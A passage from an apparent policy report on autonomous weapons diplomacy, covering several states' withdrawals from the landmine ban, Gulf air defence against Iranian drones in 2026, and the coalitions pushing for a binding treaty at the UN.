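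| State | Withdrawal from the mine ban took effect | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 28 December 2025 | never joined |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | never joined |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | left on 6 March 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | never joined |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | never joined |
| Romania | gave no notice in 2025 | never joined |

The five governments explained their positions to the disarmament committee on 4 November 2025, after the annual vote on the mine ban. Finland, which shares more than 1,300 km of border with Russia, wants to include mines in its defences again. Its delegate called them "defensive tools" and said Finland would keep them in storage in peacetime, except for training and exercises. Poland said it had to preserve the credibility of its defence as a front-line member of NATO and the European Union. Estonia cited a thorough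 reassessment of its security needs, and Latvia spoke of giving its armed forces more flexibility.

Lithuania made the argument from reciprocity most directly. Its delegate said that Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons widely in Ukraine, and that Lithuania "cannot accept unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". Latvia similarly said that it would not have been compelled to act if Russia had kept its international obligations and had not used mines in Ukraine.

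Reciprocity can't be the whole explanation. Russia was outside the mine ban when all five states joined it, and Finland and Poland did so as late as 2012. They accepted then that the treaty would bind them and not Russia. After February 2022, they thought an invasion was more likely. A one-sided limit is easier to accept when a government doesn't expect to need the weapon, and these governments now thought they might need mines.

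The treaties' exit rules also gave them a reason to withdraw early. Under both, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. A government that might want mines during an invasion therefore has to leave beforehand. Ukraine, a party to the mine ban, was already at war and could not leave this way. Russia's delegate told the committee that Ukraine should have destroyed its stockpile by 2010 but never did, and called the treaty weak and unreliable.

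The military case for leaving the Ottawa Convention is plausible but narrow. Minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and they are more effective when drones watch them, because soldiers who slow down to clear a path are easy to find. But many of the mines that stopped Ukrainian vehicles were anti-tank mines, which the convention does not ban, so the five states could have laid those without leaving. Leaving lets them use anti-personnel mines, which can stop infantry and keep engineers from lifting the anti-tank mines. Anti-personnel mines matter more now that both armies in Ukraine attack in small groups on foot.

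### The objections

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects in principle to the argument from reciprocity. Humanitarian law exists for wartime, when the temptation to break it is strongest, and a state's duties towards civilians don't lapse when its enemy ignores them. The ICRC also considers the military value of anti-personnel mines small compared with the harm they do, much of it to civilians and long after the fighting has ended.

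Lithuania told the committee that its forces would keep applying the principle of distinction, which requires an army to tell soldiers from civilians. Soldiers can apply it when they decide where to lay a mine, fence the field and record the mine's position, but ten years later the mine can still explode under a soldier or a civilian. Finland's promise to keep its mines in storage answers this objection better, because it at least postpones the danger until there is a war.

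The remaining parties used annual UN resolutions to protest against the withdrawals. Judging by the replies of Lithuania and the United States, the resolutions on mines and on cluster munitions both expressed regret. Japan introduced the mines resolution with Zambia and Cambodia, which still has many mines in the ground from its own wars. The General Assembly adopted it in December by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Only Russia voted against. Finland and the three Baltic states had abstained in the committee, where Lithuania said the regret should be directed at the security situation that had made its decisions necessary.

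The United States supported the states that were leaving. Its delegate said that strengthening one's own and one's allies' defences in this way was "not regrettable, but commendable". For this reason the United States voted against the resolution on cluster munitions after years of abstaining. Russia, which had never accepted either ban, accused its neighbours of shirking obligations that no longer suited them.

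Singapore took the most unusual position. It voted for both resolutions and has long refused to export either weapon. But speaking "as a small state", it also warned that blanket bans may be counterproductive, since no one can disregard a country's right to defend itself. Singapore has joined neither treaty, so it supports them at the UN without being bound by them. A state could likewise vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons without accepting binding limits on its own.

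The most serious objection is that the withdrawals set a precedent. If parties leave a ban when they begin to fear a war, it restrains mainly those who feel safe. Five withdrawals do not prove that this will happen everywhere, and the United Nations recorded 154 votes for the mine treaty in the committee that same morning. But the five states that left were prosperous democracies that had paid for mine clearance abroad for decades. Finland alone has spent €125 million on it since 1991. If states like these left, others with a dangerous neighbour may well do the same.

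### Why mines are an imperfect analogy

In December 2025, only Poland among the six abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, and none opposed it, although Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty and five states were withdrawing from the mine ban. These votes do not support the conclusion that states which drop old bans will also refuse new ones.

Keeping the mine ban meant giving up a weapon that these armies understand and can buy or make cheaply, whereas voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons does not require them to give up anything. Even a two-tier treaty might require them to give up little, because it would still permit some autonomous weapons, while the Ottawa Convention has no category of permitted anti-personnel mines.

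A buried mine is like a very crude autonomous weapon, though governments deal with mines under separate rules. It applies force without further human action, attacking whoever sets it off, and nobody decides at that moment whether the person is a soldier. A state that wants such mines back evidently does not regard a human decision before each killing as an absolute requirement. Its support for talks on autonomous weapons therefore probably doesn't rest on the principle that only people may decide to kill, though it might still fear machines that move, search and make mistakes over a large area.

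### Why four states stopped abstaining

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained on the 2024 resolution. Finland neither abstained nor voted against it. A year later, only Poland among the five abstained again. The other four very probably voted yes, although the UN's account does not list the states in favour and 16 of the 193 members did not vote.

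All six explained their position in advance, in a statement the United Kingdom read on 4 November for 15 countries, which also included Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The 15 welcomed the resolution's support for the CCW's expert group and its call on the group to finish its work. They insisted that any negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", which leaves room for a political declaration instead of a treaty. They said the CCW offered the best chance of an approach that every state could accept.

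The statement fits the changes in the text. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW and open to every UN member. It noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" of a binding instrument. The UN General Assembly's 2025 text refers to his calls to "commence" them and adds his remark that the CCW's work is going in the right direction. It notes the 2025 New York consultations "with appreciation" but schedules no more, and it asks the CCW's parties to complete their draft. A government that had abstained because it did not want a rival forum had much less to object to in the 2025 text.

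The 2023 vote also suggests that the four states' abstentions in 2024 were the exception. The 2023 resolution, the first on the subject, mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report, and none of the six states opposed it or abstained in the committee vote. The four therefore supported a report, abstained in 2024 when the Assembly created a new forum, and voted in favour again when it sent the work back to the CCW.

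Political alignment with Washington explains less. The United States is not among the opponents or abstainers that Human Rights Watch lists for 2024, but it voted against the resolution in 2025, while the four states moved in the opposite direction. They had clear warning of the American position, because the American delegate had objected to the phrase "with a view to future negotiations" and to the praise for the New York meetings. They may have wanted to vote with other Europeans, or to join the majority before the CCW's 2026 conference, but their joint statement mentions neither motive.

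There is even less sign that the four states changed their view of the weapons. Human Rights Watch observed in 2024 that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI, which suggests that they abstained to protect those programmes. But the four moved towards the resolution in 2025, when Russian drones were crossing NATO's borders and these governments were looking for automated defences. If protecting their programmes had been the reason for abstaining, they should have become more cautious that year. The joint statement contains nothing about what autonomous weapons do in war, or about Ukraine.

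Poland's vote is hard to explain by the text alone. Poland joined the same statement but abstained, as did Turkey. It may have thought that the reference to future negotiations prejudged their outcome, or been unwilling to support a text that the United States opposed. Poland spoke only about mines in its own name that day. The joint statement was loose enough to be consistent with either vote, so it doesn't show how much any of these governments wants rules.

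Their preference for the CCW may partly reflect their experience with the mine ban. States negotiated both the Ottawa and Oslo conventions outside the CCW, without Russia's agreement, and Russia's neighbours were bound when Russia was not. In the CCW, Russia would have to consent before negotiations could begin. It could still refuse to ratify the result, but its neighbours would be less likely to face another treaty written without it. None of the six has given this reason publicly, but it would make leaving the mine ban consistent with supporting talks on autonomous weapons in the same month.

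Russia can also use that rule to prevent any agreement, and the six have not been prominent in trying to overcome it. Automated Decision Research counted speeches at the expert group's March 2026 session and named none of the six among the most active countries. It did name several of their partners from the joint statement, including the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea, so the six may have been content to let others speak for them.

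## Gulf states: drone attacks and automated air defence

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 812 drones in the first four days of the 2026 war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to defence ministry figures in Al-Monitor (2026). By comparison, Poland faced about 20 Russian drones on its worst night of 2025. The Gulf monarchies can pay for some of the world's most expensive air defences but have few citizens to operate them, so they have good reason to let automated systems shoot down drones.

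Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE count as small states when the adversary is Iran, although the UAE has a modern air force and all four host American troops. Saudi Arabia is a borderline case.

### Abqaiq and Abu Dhabi

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant, and the Khurais oilfield. The Saudi defence ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, three of which fell short. It reported no interceptions. The attack temporarily halved production at Aramco, the state oil company, according to Gulf Times' *How Aramco learned to keep pumping oil under fire* (2026). Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. The kingdom had set up its Patriot missile batteries mainly to stop ballistic missiles from Yemen, but the drones and cruise missiles flew low and apparently came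 from the north.

The Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, on 17 January 2022. Fuel tankers exploded at a depot, killing three workers, and a fire broke out at the airport. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the attackers had used drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, and that the defences had stopped several but not all of them. The UAE gave no full count. A week later it said it had intercepted two more ballistic missiles.

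### The 2026 war

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack of 28 February by firing at the Gulf states, which host American bases. The table compares two counts of what Iran and its allies launched before the ceasefire of 8 April. The first is from Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states*, published by a Washington think tank. The second is from Jalal's *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*.

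| State | Drones, Long War Journal | Drones, Jalal | Missiles, Long War Journal | Missiles, Jalal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,256 | 2,221 | 563 | 546 |
| Kuwait | 852 | 803 | 369 | 365 |
| Saudi Arabia | about 612 | 846 | 68 | 85 |
| Bahrain | at least 523 | 477 | 194 | 188 |
| Qatar | 69 | 111 | 196 | 205 |

The counts match closely for the UAE and Kuwait, whose defence ministries published running totals. They differ most for drones fired at Saudi Arabia, a figure Long War Journal had to calculate itself. Its figures for Bahrain include only what the defences shot down.

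The UAE reported intercepting 755 of 812 drones (93 percent) by 3 March and 1,359 of 1,440 by 9 March, according to Kiprinform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks during US-Israeli air war* (2026). Of the 628 drones added to the count in those six days, only 24 got through. The crews may have improved, but they also faced fewer drones at once. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* records 867 drones and 339 missiles across the region on 1 March, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day for the rest of the week. Qatar stopped only 24 of its first 39 drones. These are the defenders' own figures, and no outsider has checked them.

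ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) gives a much worse picture. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, counted 172 attacks on oil plants, airports and other non-military sites between 28 February and 30 July. More than 70 percent of the attacks caused damage or a fire, and 25 attacks killed or injured people. Defences fully stopped only 5 of 43 attacks in Kuwait, compared with 18 of 27 in Saudi Arabia.

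Both sets of numbers can be right, because the ministries count drones and ACLED counts attacks. If a defence stops 94 percent of drones and twenty drones fly at one refinery, the chance that at least one gets through is about 71 percent. Most attacks probably involved fewer drones. But ACLED can only assign a drone to a refinery if it knows where the drone was going, which is much easier to tell when there is a fire.

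The ceasefire did not last. On 27 July drones hit Abqaiq again, and satellite images showed burn marks around four of its six large spherical tanks, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Abqaiq oil processing facility* (2026). In September drones burnt down a pumping station on Aramco's biggest pipeline, but Gulf Times reports that pumping resumed within days. On 18 November Kuwait and Bahrain were still reporting Iranian attacks, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen said it had destroyed a Houthi cruise missile bound for Riyadh (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026).

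In the summer after the April ceasefire, diplomacy probably protected the UAE's refineries at least as well as any weapon it could have bought. The UAE restored flights and trade with Iran after the ceasefire, and ACLED recorded no Iranian attacks on its non-military sites between 17 June and the end of July. Kuwait and Bahrain, which remained hostile and attacked Iran in early July, suffered 17 such attacks over roughly the same period. Iran also had other reasons for its choice of targets, including the American bases.

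### What it costs to stop a drone

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to CSIS. Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*, a Ukrainian article that credits Reuters and CSIS, puts the price of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000. A defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. Crews often fire two to be safe, which doubles the ratio.

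Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000 each, and Ukrainian officials say that more than 60 percent succeed. At $3,000 each and a 60 percent success rate, destroying a Shahed costs about $5,000, a tenth to a quarter of the Shahed's own price. For the 1,359 drones that the UAE had stopped by 9 March, the bill would be about $6.8 million with interceptor drones, or $5.4 billion with one Patriot missile per drone. The UAE's actual bill was in between, since it also has shorter-range systems with much cheaper missiles. The estimate for interceptor drones leaves out radars, crews and training.

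These ratios don't include the value of what the defender is protecting. If a Shahed is about to hit Abqaiq and only a Patriot can stop it, firing the Patriot is an easy decision. Losing half of an output of 10 million barrels a day would cost $300 million a day at $60 a barrel.

Slow missile production is a harder problem for a rich state than cost, because the state can run out of missiles it could easily afford to replace. According to Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. By August, ACLED was warning that shrinking stocks made successful attacks more likely, and that American forces had reportedly let through some weapons that did not threaten them. Using cheap interceptor drones against Shaheds saves Patriots for ballistic missiles, which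 the drones can't stop.

### Many targets and one operator

A Shahed-136 flies at about 185 km/h. If radar detects a group of them 20 km away, the crew has about six and a half minutes before they arrive. An operator who needs 30 seconds to look at each drone, decide that it is hostile and approve a shot can deal with about 13. If 30 arrive together, most of them get through. Iran has also used the jet-powered Shahed-238. At 500 km/h, a group of those detected at the same distance would leave time for fewer than five decisions.

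More operators would help, but they have to avoid shooting at the same drone, and a country with few soldiers may not have them. The alternative is an automatic engagement mode, which armies and navies have had for decades in systems such as the Patriot and the Phalanx, a ship's gun. It works roughly like this:

1. Before an attack, an operator marks the zone in which the system may fire and the corridors that airliners and friendly aircraft use.
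2. He sets the type of target, for example anything of a certain speed, height and direction that does not answer a coded radio signal identifying it as friendly.
3. The radar follows everything in the zone, and software compares each object with the description.
4. The software ranks the matches by how soon they will arrive, assigns a weapon to each and fires.
5. The operator watches and can stop the system.

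In this mode a person approves a set of conditions instead of a particular target, which makes the system an autonomous weapon. It is still one even though the operator can stop it, and with 30 drones on the screen they have little time to do so.

It is not publicly known how often Gulf crews used automatic modes in 2026. The interception figures would look the same either way.

### What the Gulf has bought

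Gulf governments announced or approved more than $5 billion in defence contracts between the start of the war and mid-September, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* cites a projection that Gulf governments' defence spending will rise by at least 20 percent in three years.

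Ukraine has become an important source of advice. In March President Zelensky said that 228 Ukrainian specialists were working in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan, according to The Jerusalem Post. They concentrated on Shahed drones, while local crews dealt with ballistic missiles. Later that month Ukraine signed ten-year defence partnerships with three Gulf states. Vakulina (2026) reports that Ukraine offered them a complete system that included interceptors, electronic warfare and naval drones.

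Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman want to add interceptor drones to their existing defences immediately, according to the Moshe Dayan Center, an Israeli research institute. Qatar is fitting Ukrainian systems and software into a network it is building with Western companies. The UAE acts more like an investor, buying stakes in Ukrainian start-ups.

The UAE also secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors from the Ukrainian company Skyfall. But the first deliveries ran into a critical shortage of operators, as Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported in April. By August the American company Powerus was making interceptor drones inside the UAE (Martin, *US firm to start building antidrone tech in the UAE*, 2026).

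In November an unnamed Middle Eastern country ordered $405 million worth of LOCUST X3 anti-drone lasers, according to Militarnyi's *Unknown Middle Eastern Country Orders LOCUST Laser Systems to Counter Drones* (2026). The buyer may be a Gulf state, but Israel, Jordan and others also have reason to want them.

There is little evidence of how much autonomy came with these purchases. Even in Ukraine, people still fly most interceptor drones. Kateryna Bondar writes in the CSIS analysis that onboard AI lets interceptors recognise targets and divide them among themselves, but she is describing what the technology can do and what American forces should buy. Skyfall's trouble in the UAE suggests that its interceptors still need trained people. The shortage of such people also gives the UAE a strong reason to ask for software that needs fewer of them, just as a shortage of FPV pilots did for Ukraine.

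### Selling attack drones

The UAE also makes attack weapons. Its state-owned EDGE Group assembles drones and missiles near Abu Dhabi, including the Shadow 50, a loitering munition. Executives told AFP that the war had brought a wave of new orders and that the company was planning a major expansion in Europe, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026).

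Like Turkey, the government that owns EDGE has a commercial reason to care how a treaty defines autonomous weapons, whether or not the Shadow 50 can choose its own targets. A country that only bought air defences would have much less at stake.

### Why rules would probably permit automated air defence

An air-defence system that fires only at incoming drones and missiles avoids the main objection to autonomous weapons, because it doesn't choose people as targets. Its targets are also easier to recognise than a soldier who may be surrendering. A Shahed drone has a characteristic size and speed, and nobody on board. The system usually operates over the defender's own territory, and the crew can switch it off when the attack ends. Such a system would roughly meet the limits the Red Cross proposed.

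Falling debris can still kill people. In a city that danger exists whoever orders the shot, and letting the drone through may be worse.

The argument is weaker when crewed aircraft are also flying. On 2 March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the American military's statement, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

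Reports disagree about what shot down the three American F-15Es. New Lines Magazine wrote soon afterwards that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, and discussed the system's software. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, responding to drones, fired three missiles at the jets. American officials had not publicly confirmed that account. If it is correct, the mistake was the pilot's and the incident is not evidence against automation. If a Patriot was responsible, we would still need to know whether it was firing automatically.

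Both people and software have failed in this way before. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, under pressure, believed it was diving towards them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot's software wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the American crew fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained operators of the Patriot, a system designed for heavy missile attacks, to trust its software. The Gulf states now face such attacks near some of the world's busiest airports.

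A sensible rule would therefore have to cover more than the type of target. It could allow automatic fire at small, slow objects outside the air corridors, and require a person to approve a shot at anything that might have a crew. This would add little delay when firing at Shaheds. The rule would be harder to apply to jet-powered drones and cruise missiles, which look more like crewed aircraft on radar.

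Defensive weapons can be used to attack. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities. An interceptor drone would be easier to convert, because it already has an explosive, a camera and software that recognises shapes. An army could train the software on trucks instead of Shaheds and send the drone across the border. A treaty that exempted "defensive systems" would therefore be easy to evade. A better treaty would limit where a weapon may search and what it may attack, although inspectors would struggle to check those settings.

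### Gulf positions at the United Nations

All six Gulf monarchies belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members in the CCW have called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The movement has about 120 members, so its statements are weak evidence of any one government's view. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have the largest arms industries of the six, abstained in 2023 on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

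The Gulf states' experience of drones gives them no obvious reason to seek a treaty on autonomy. Like the drones that defeated Armenia, most of those that hit the Gulf would remain legal under a ban on autonomous weapons, because a Shahed-136 normally flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch. A carelessly written ban could even restrict the systems that shoot drones down.

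## States that seek a treaty, with and without drone wars of their own

By August 2026, 130 countries supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one. Much of the work towards a treaty has come from Costa Rica, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Panama and the Caribbean states, which have not fought a drone war. If losing to drones made governments want rules, states like Armenia should be leading instead.

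In 2024 the UN invited every government to send its views on autonomous weapons. The collection of replies that the UN General Assembly published that July includes none from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Sudan or Ukraine, although all seven had seen recent drone wars. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with no army, did reply. Some of the seven may have been too busy fighting, though Israel, Russia and the State of Palestine, which were also at war, replied. Most of the governments with direct experience of drones left it to others to argue for a treaty in writing.

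### Leaders without an enemy

Costa Rica, Panama, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are not small states in the sense used here, because none is preparing to fight a stronger enemy. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Panama dissolved its own after the American invasion of 1989. Austria and Ireland are neutral and have friendly neighbours. New Zealand's nearest large neighbour is Australia, an ally. In the Caribbean, Guyana comes closest to fitting the definition, since Venezuela has long claimed about two-thirds of its territory.

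These governments don't all want the same treaty. Costa Rica, which described itself to the UN as an "unarmed democracy", wants a complete ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control usually means that a person understands the weapon, can limit what it does and can stop it. New Zealand thinks a blanket ban would not be constructive, because autonomous weapons that meet legal and ethical requirements may have legitimate military benefits.

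Austria and Ireland support the two-tier approach. Austria would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This wording is looser than the Red Cross's proposal, because a government could argue that some attacks on people don't meet that description.

Several of these countries had already led campaigns against other weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the few states that organised the negotiations on cluster munitions, which ended in Dublin in 2008. A Costa Rican ambassador chaired the 2017 talks that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by two Human Rights Watch staff who want a new treaty, cites both agreements and the mine ban, and argues that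 like-minded states can write a strong treaty in 15 months or less if they decide by vote.

The precedents are good evidence of how quickly a treaty can be negotiated, but much weaker evidence of what it achieves. The United States, Russia and China joined none of the three treaties, and some of Russia's neighbours have left the mine ban. The earlier campaigns help explain who leads this one. A foreign ministry with a few disarmament specialists can't change the military balance, but it can draft a resolution, find sponsors and host a conference, and it improves with practice. Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 with 43 co-sponsors, and 152 states voted for it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

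### Five conferences

Between February 2023 and April 2024, supporters of new rules held five conferences, all outside the CCW.

| Conference | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica, February 2023 | Nearly all Latin American and Caribbean states | Communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument |
| Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023 | Members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | Declaration calling for a binding instrument, including a ban on weapons that target people |
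| Manila, Philippines, December 2023 | States and experts from the Indo-Pacific | Report by the Philippines, which itself wants a new CCW protocol |
| Freetown, Sierra Leone, April 2024 | Members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | Communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument |
| Vienna, Austria, April 2024 | 144 countries | Austrian summary committing its supporters to work for a legal instrument |

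The Belén meeting came a week after two weaker initiatives. On 16 February 2023, the United States proposed a political declaration on military AI, and a conference in The Hague ended with a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed. The call warned that states that adopt AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage. The Belén Communiqué calls for legally binding prohibitions and regulations and does not include this warning. More than 30 states adopted it, and the United States and Russia attended as observers.

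Belén also included countries that had no say in Geneva. Article 36, a British disarmament group, welcomed the communiqué in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, partly because it brought in Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW. InDepthNews reported that the Port of Spain meeting also aimed to recruit such states, and that Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general planned to recommend national legislation. New Zealand wrote in its submission that most CCW parties are in the global North, whereas every state belongs to the General Assembly.

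The CARICOM declaration adopted in Port of Spain was the strictest text. It includes a commitment to prohibit weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. Few governments had gone that far a year later. Of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states that Automated Decision Research summarised in August 2024, 35 clearly supported a binding instrument, but only 12 mentioned the need to ban weapons that target people.

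It is less clear whom the Freetown text commits. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the members support urgent negotiations but also endorse "working towards the emergence of a common regional position". A month later Sierra Leone told the UN that the communiqué was already the members' agreed position. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which all use armed drones against insurgents, had announced in January that they were leaving ECOWAS.

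The Vienna conference drew the most participants, more than 1,000 by Human Rights Watch's (2024) count. The foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke. Austria's minister, Alexander Schallenberg, described a "strong convergence" on banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. But by August only 32 states had endorsed the Austrian summary, fewer than a quarter of the states that attended. Attending did not commit a government to anything, and many of the governments present evidently did not want to commit themselves.

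Fewer governments reached this view independently than the number of declarations suggests. The texts share much of their language, and the Freetown communiqué cites the two earlier ones. Campaigners and local organisations also helped run the conferences. Stop Killer Robots was a partner at Port of Spain, and the Philippines organised the Manila meeting with Nonviolence International Southeast Asia. "Digital dehumanisation", a phrase Stop Killer Robots often uses, appears in both the Caribbean and West African texts. Officials still had to agree to the wording, but a government that has never studied autonomous weapons can sign a ready-made text quite easily.

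### Gangs, insurgents and stronger states

The most concrete reason Caribbean and West African governments give for seeking a treaty is the danger that armed groups will obtain the weapons. The Caribbean Community's agency for crime and security hosted the Port of Spain meeting, and its account, published by CARICOM, mentions gangs, terrorists and border security. In *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, the diplomat Sir Ronald Sanders (2023) distinguished autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones and called the autonomous ones "a clear and present danger to the Caribbean".

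Costa Rica told the UN that criminal groups could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, hold territory and attack police and emergency services. It said they might also hack a weapon and change its targets.

How far a treaty would help is uncertain. Gangs won't sign it, so it would have to work by stopping states and companies from making or selling weapons that might end up with gangs. The Philippines suggests export controls that could cover algorithms for finding targets. Such controls might keep a factory-built loitering munition out of a gang's hands but would do little about a commercial quadcopter with copied software. A gang can also do much of the same harm with an ordinary piloted drone, which none of the five conferences proposed to ban.

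The second set of reasons concerns inequality. The Freetown communiqué warns that new technology may reinforce social, political and economic inequalities if states do not develop it equitably. In his *Keynote Address* (2024), Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, told the delegates that their countries should shape global norms and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". Singapore, which calls itself a small state although it is wealthy and well armed, told the UN that international law is critical to small states' survival.

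Ireland also worries about inequality between people, because software may misidentify some groups more often than others. It cites a review of 133 biased AI systems, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. The review looked only at systems already known to be biased, so it cannot show how common bias is in AI generally, let alone in weapons. Ireland's point that software might mistake civilian men for fighters is more relevant to a drone searching for soldiers.

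Pacific island representatives said in Manila that damage to the sea directly affects their livelihoods. They were replying to the argument, made by some strategists, that autonomous submarine warfare is relatively acceptable because few civilians are underwater.

Some governments referred to their own wars, but seldom to drones. Bio spoke of the devastating conflict in Sierra Leone, which ended in 2002, before armed drones were common. ECOWAS said inadequate international regulation of the arms trade had made the region's conflicts worse. These states have learned from experience what happens when weapons spread, but those weapons were mostly rifles and other small arms.

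Serbia came closer to presenting itself as a victim of the weapons it wanted to regulate. It told the UN that in 1999 it had suffered attacks by "similar autonomous weapons systems of only a slightly older generation". NATO bombed Yugoslavia that year with aircraft and cruise missiles, and used drones mainly for reconnaissance. People chose the cruise missiles' targets, so the missiles were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Serbia asked for strict regulation even though it had bought armed drones from China in 2020. Its memory of being bombed seems to have encouraged both policies, or at least has not led Serbia to choose between them.

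### Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan

Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan have had recent drone wars, but these were civil wars in which the governments used drones. The three countries also fit the definition of a small state poorly. They mainly show what a government that is losing ground will buy, and what it then supports at the UN.

Ethiopia's government went to war with forces from its northern region of Tigray in November 2020. A year later the Tigrayan forces were advancing on the capital, Addis Ababa. By then the government had acquired armed drones from Turkey (the Bayraktar TB2), China and Iran, and reportedly had support from the United Arab Emirates. Drones attacked the Tigrayans' long supply columns, and the Tigrayan forces withdrew in December 2021. Many analysts credit the drones with much of this reversal, although the government had also mobilised large numbers of new troops. In January 2022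 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Tigray, killed more than 50 people. Ethiopia has since added the Akinci, a larger Turkish drone, and used drones against rebels in its Amhara region.

Mali's army received its first TB2s in 2022 and used drones the following year to help retake Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg separatists had held for about a decade. Even with drones, the army suffered a heavy defeat near Tinzaouaten in July 2024, when separatists and jihadists killed many Malian soldiers and their Russian allies. The separatists said strikes on the same area a month later killed at least 21 civilians. Mali also bought Akincis, but its government had reason to fear drones too, because its opponents began using small commercial ones to drop explosives on army posts.

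Sudan's army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The army used Iranian drones, and later reportedly Turkish ones, as it recovered Khartoum, the capital, in March 2025. Two months later, RSF drones hit fuel depots and the airport at Port Sudan, which was far from the front and was then the army's seat of government. Sudan's government accuses the UAE of arming the RSF, which the UAE denies.

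Drones were still killing Sudanese civilians in late 2026. Over one weekend, attacks in three states reportedly killed at least 19 people, including 10 children (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). A Sudanese official said a single attack that autumn killed more than 150 people. Another drone attack hit a health centre in Blue Nile State and killed a Red Crescent volunteer who was giving first aid.

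Deen describes the drones in Africa's civil wars as autonomous weapons, but nothing he reports about Sudan suggests that they chose their own targets. The models used in these wars, like those that struck Armenia and the Gulf, normally attack targets or coordinates that a person has chosen. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not have ruled out the attack on the health centre. Attacking medical staff is already illegal with any weapon.

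Cuba is one of the few countries whose proposal would cover piloted drones. It asked the UN for a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons and regulates the use of "semi-autonomous weapons, including drones". This would be much more relevant to Ethiopia, Mali, Sudan and Armenia than a ban on fully autonomous weapons alone. It would also be much harder to negotiate, because dozens of armies already depend on piloted drones.

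### What African governments support abroad

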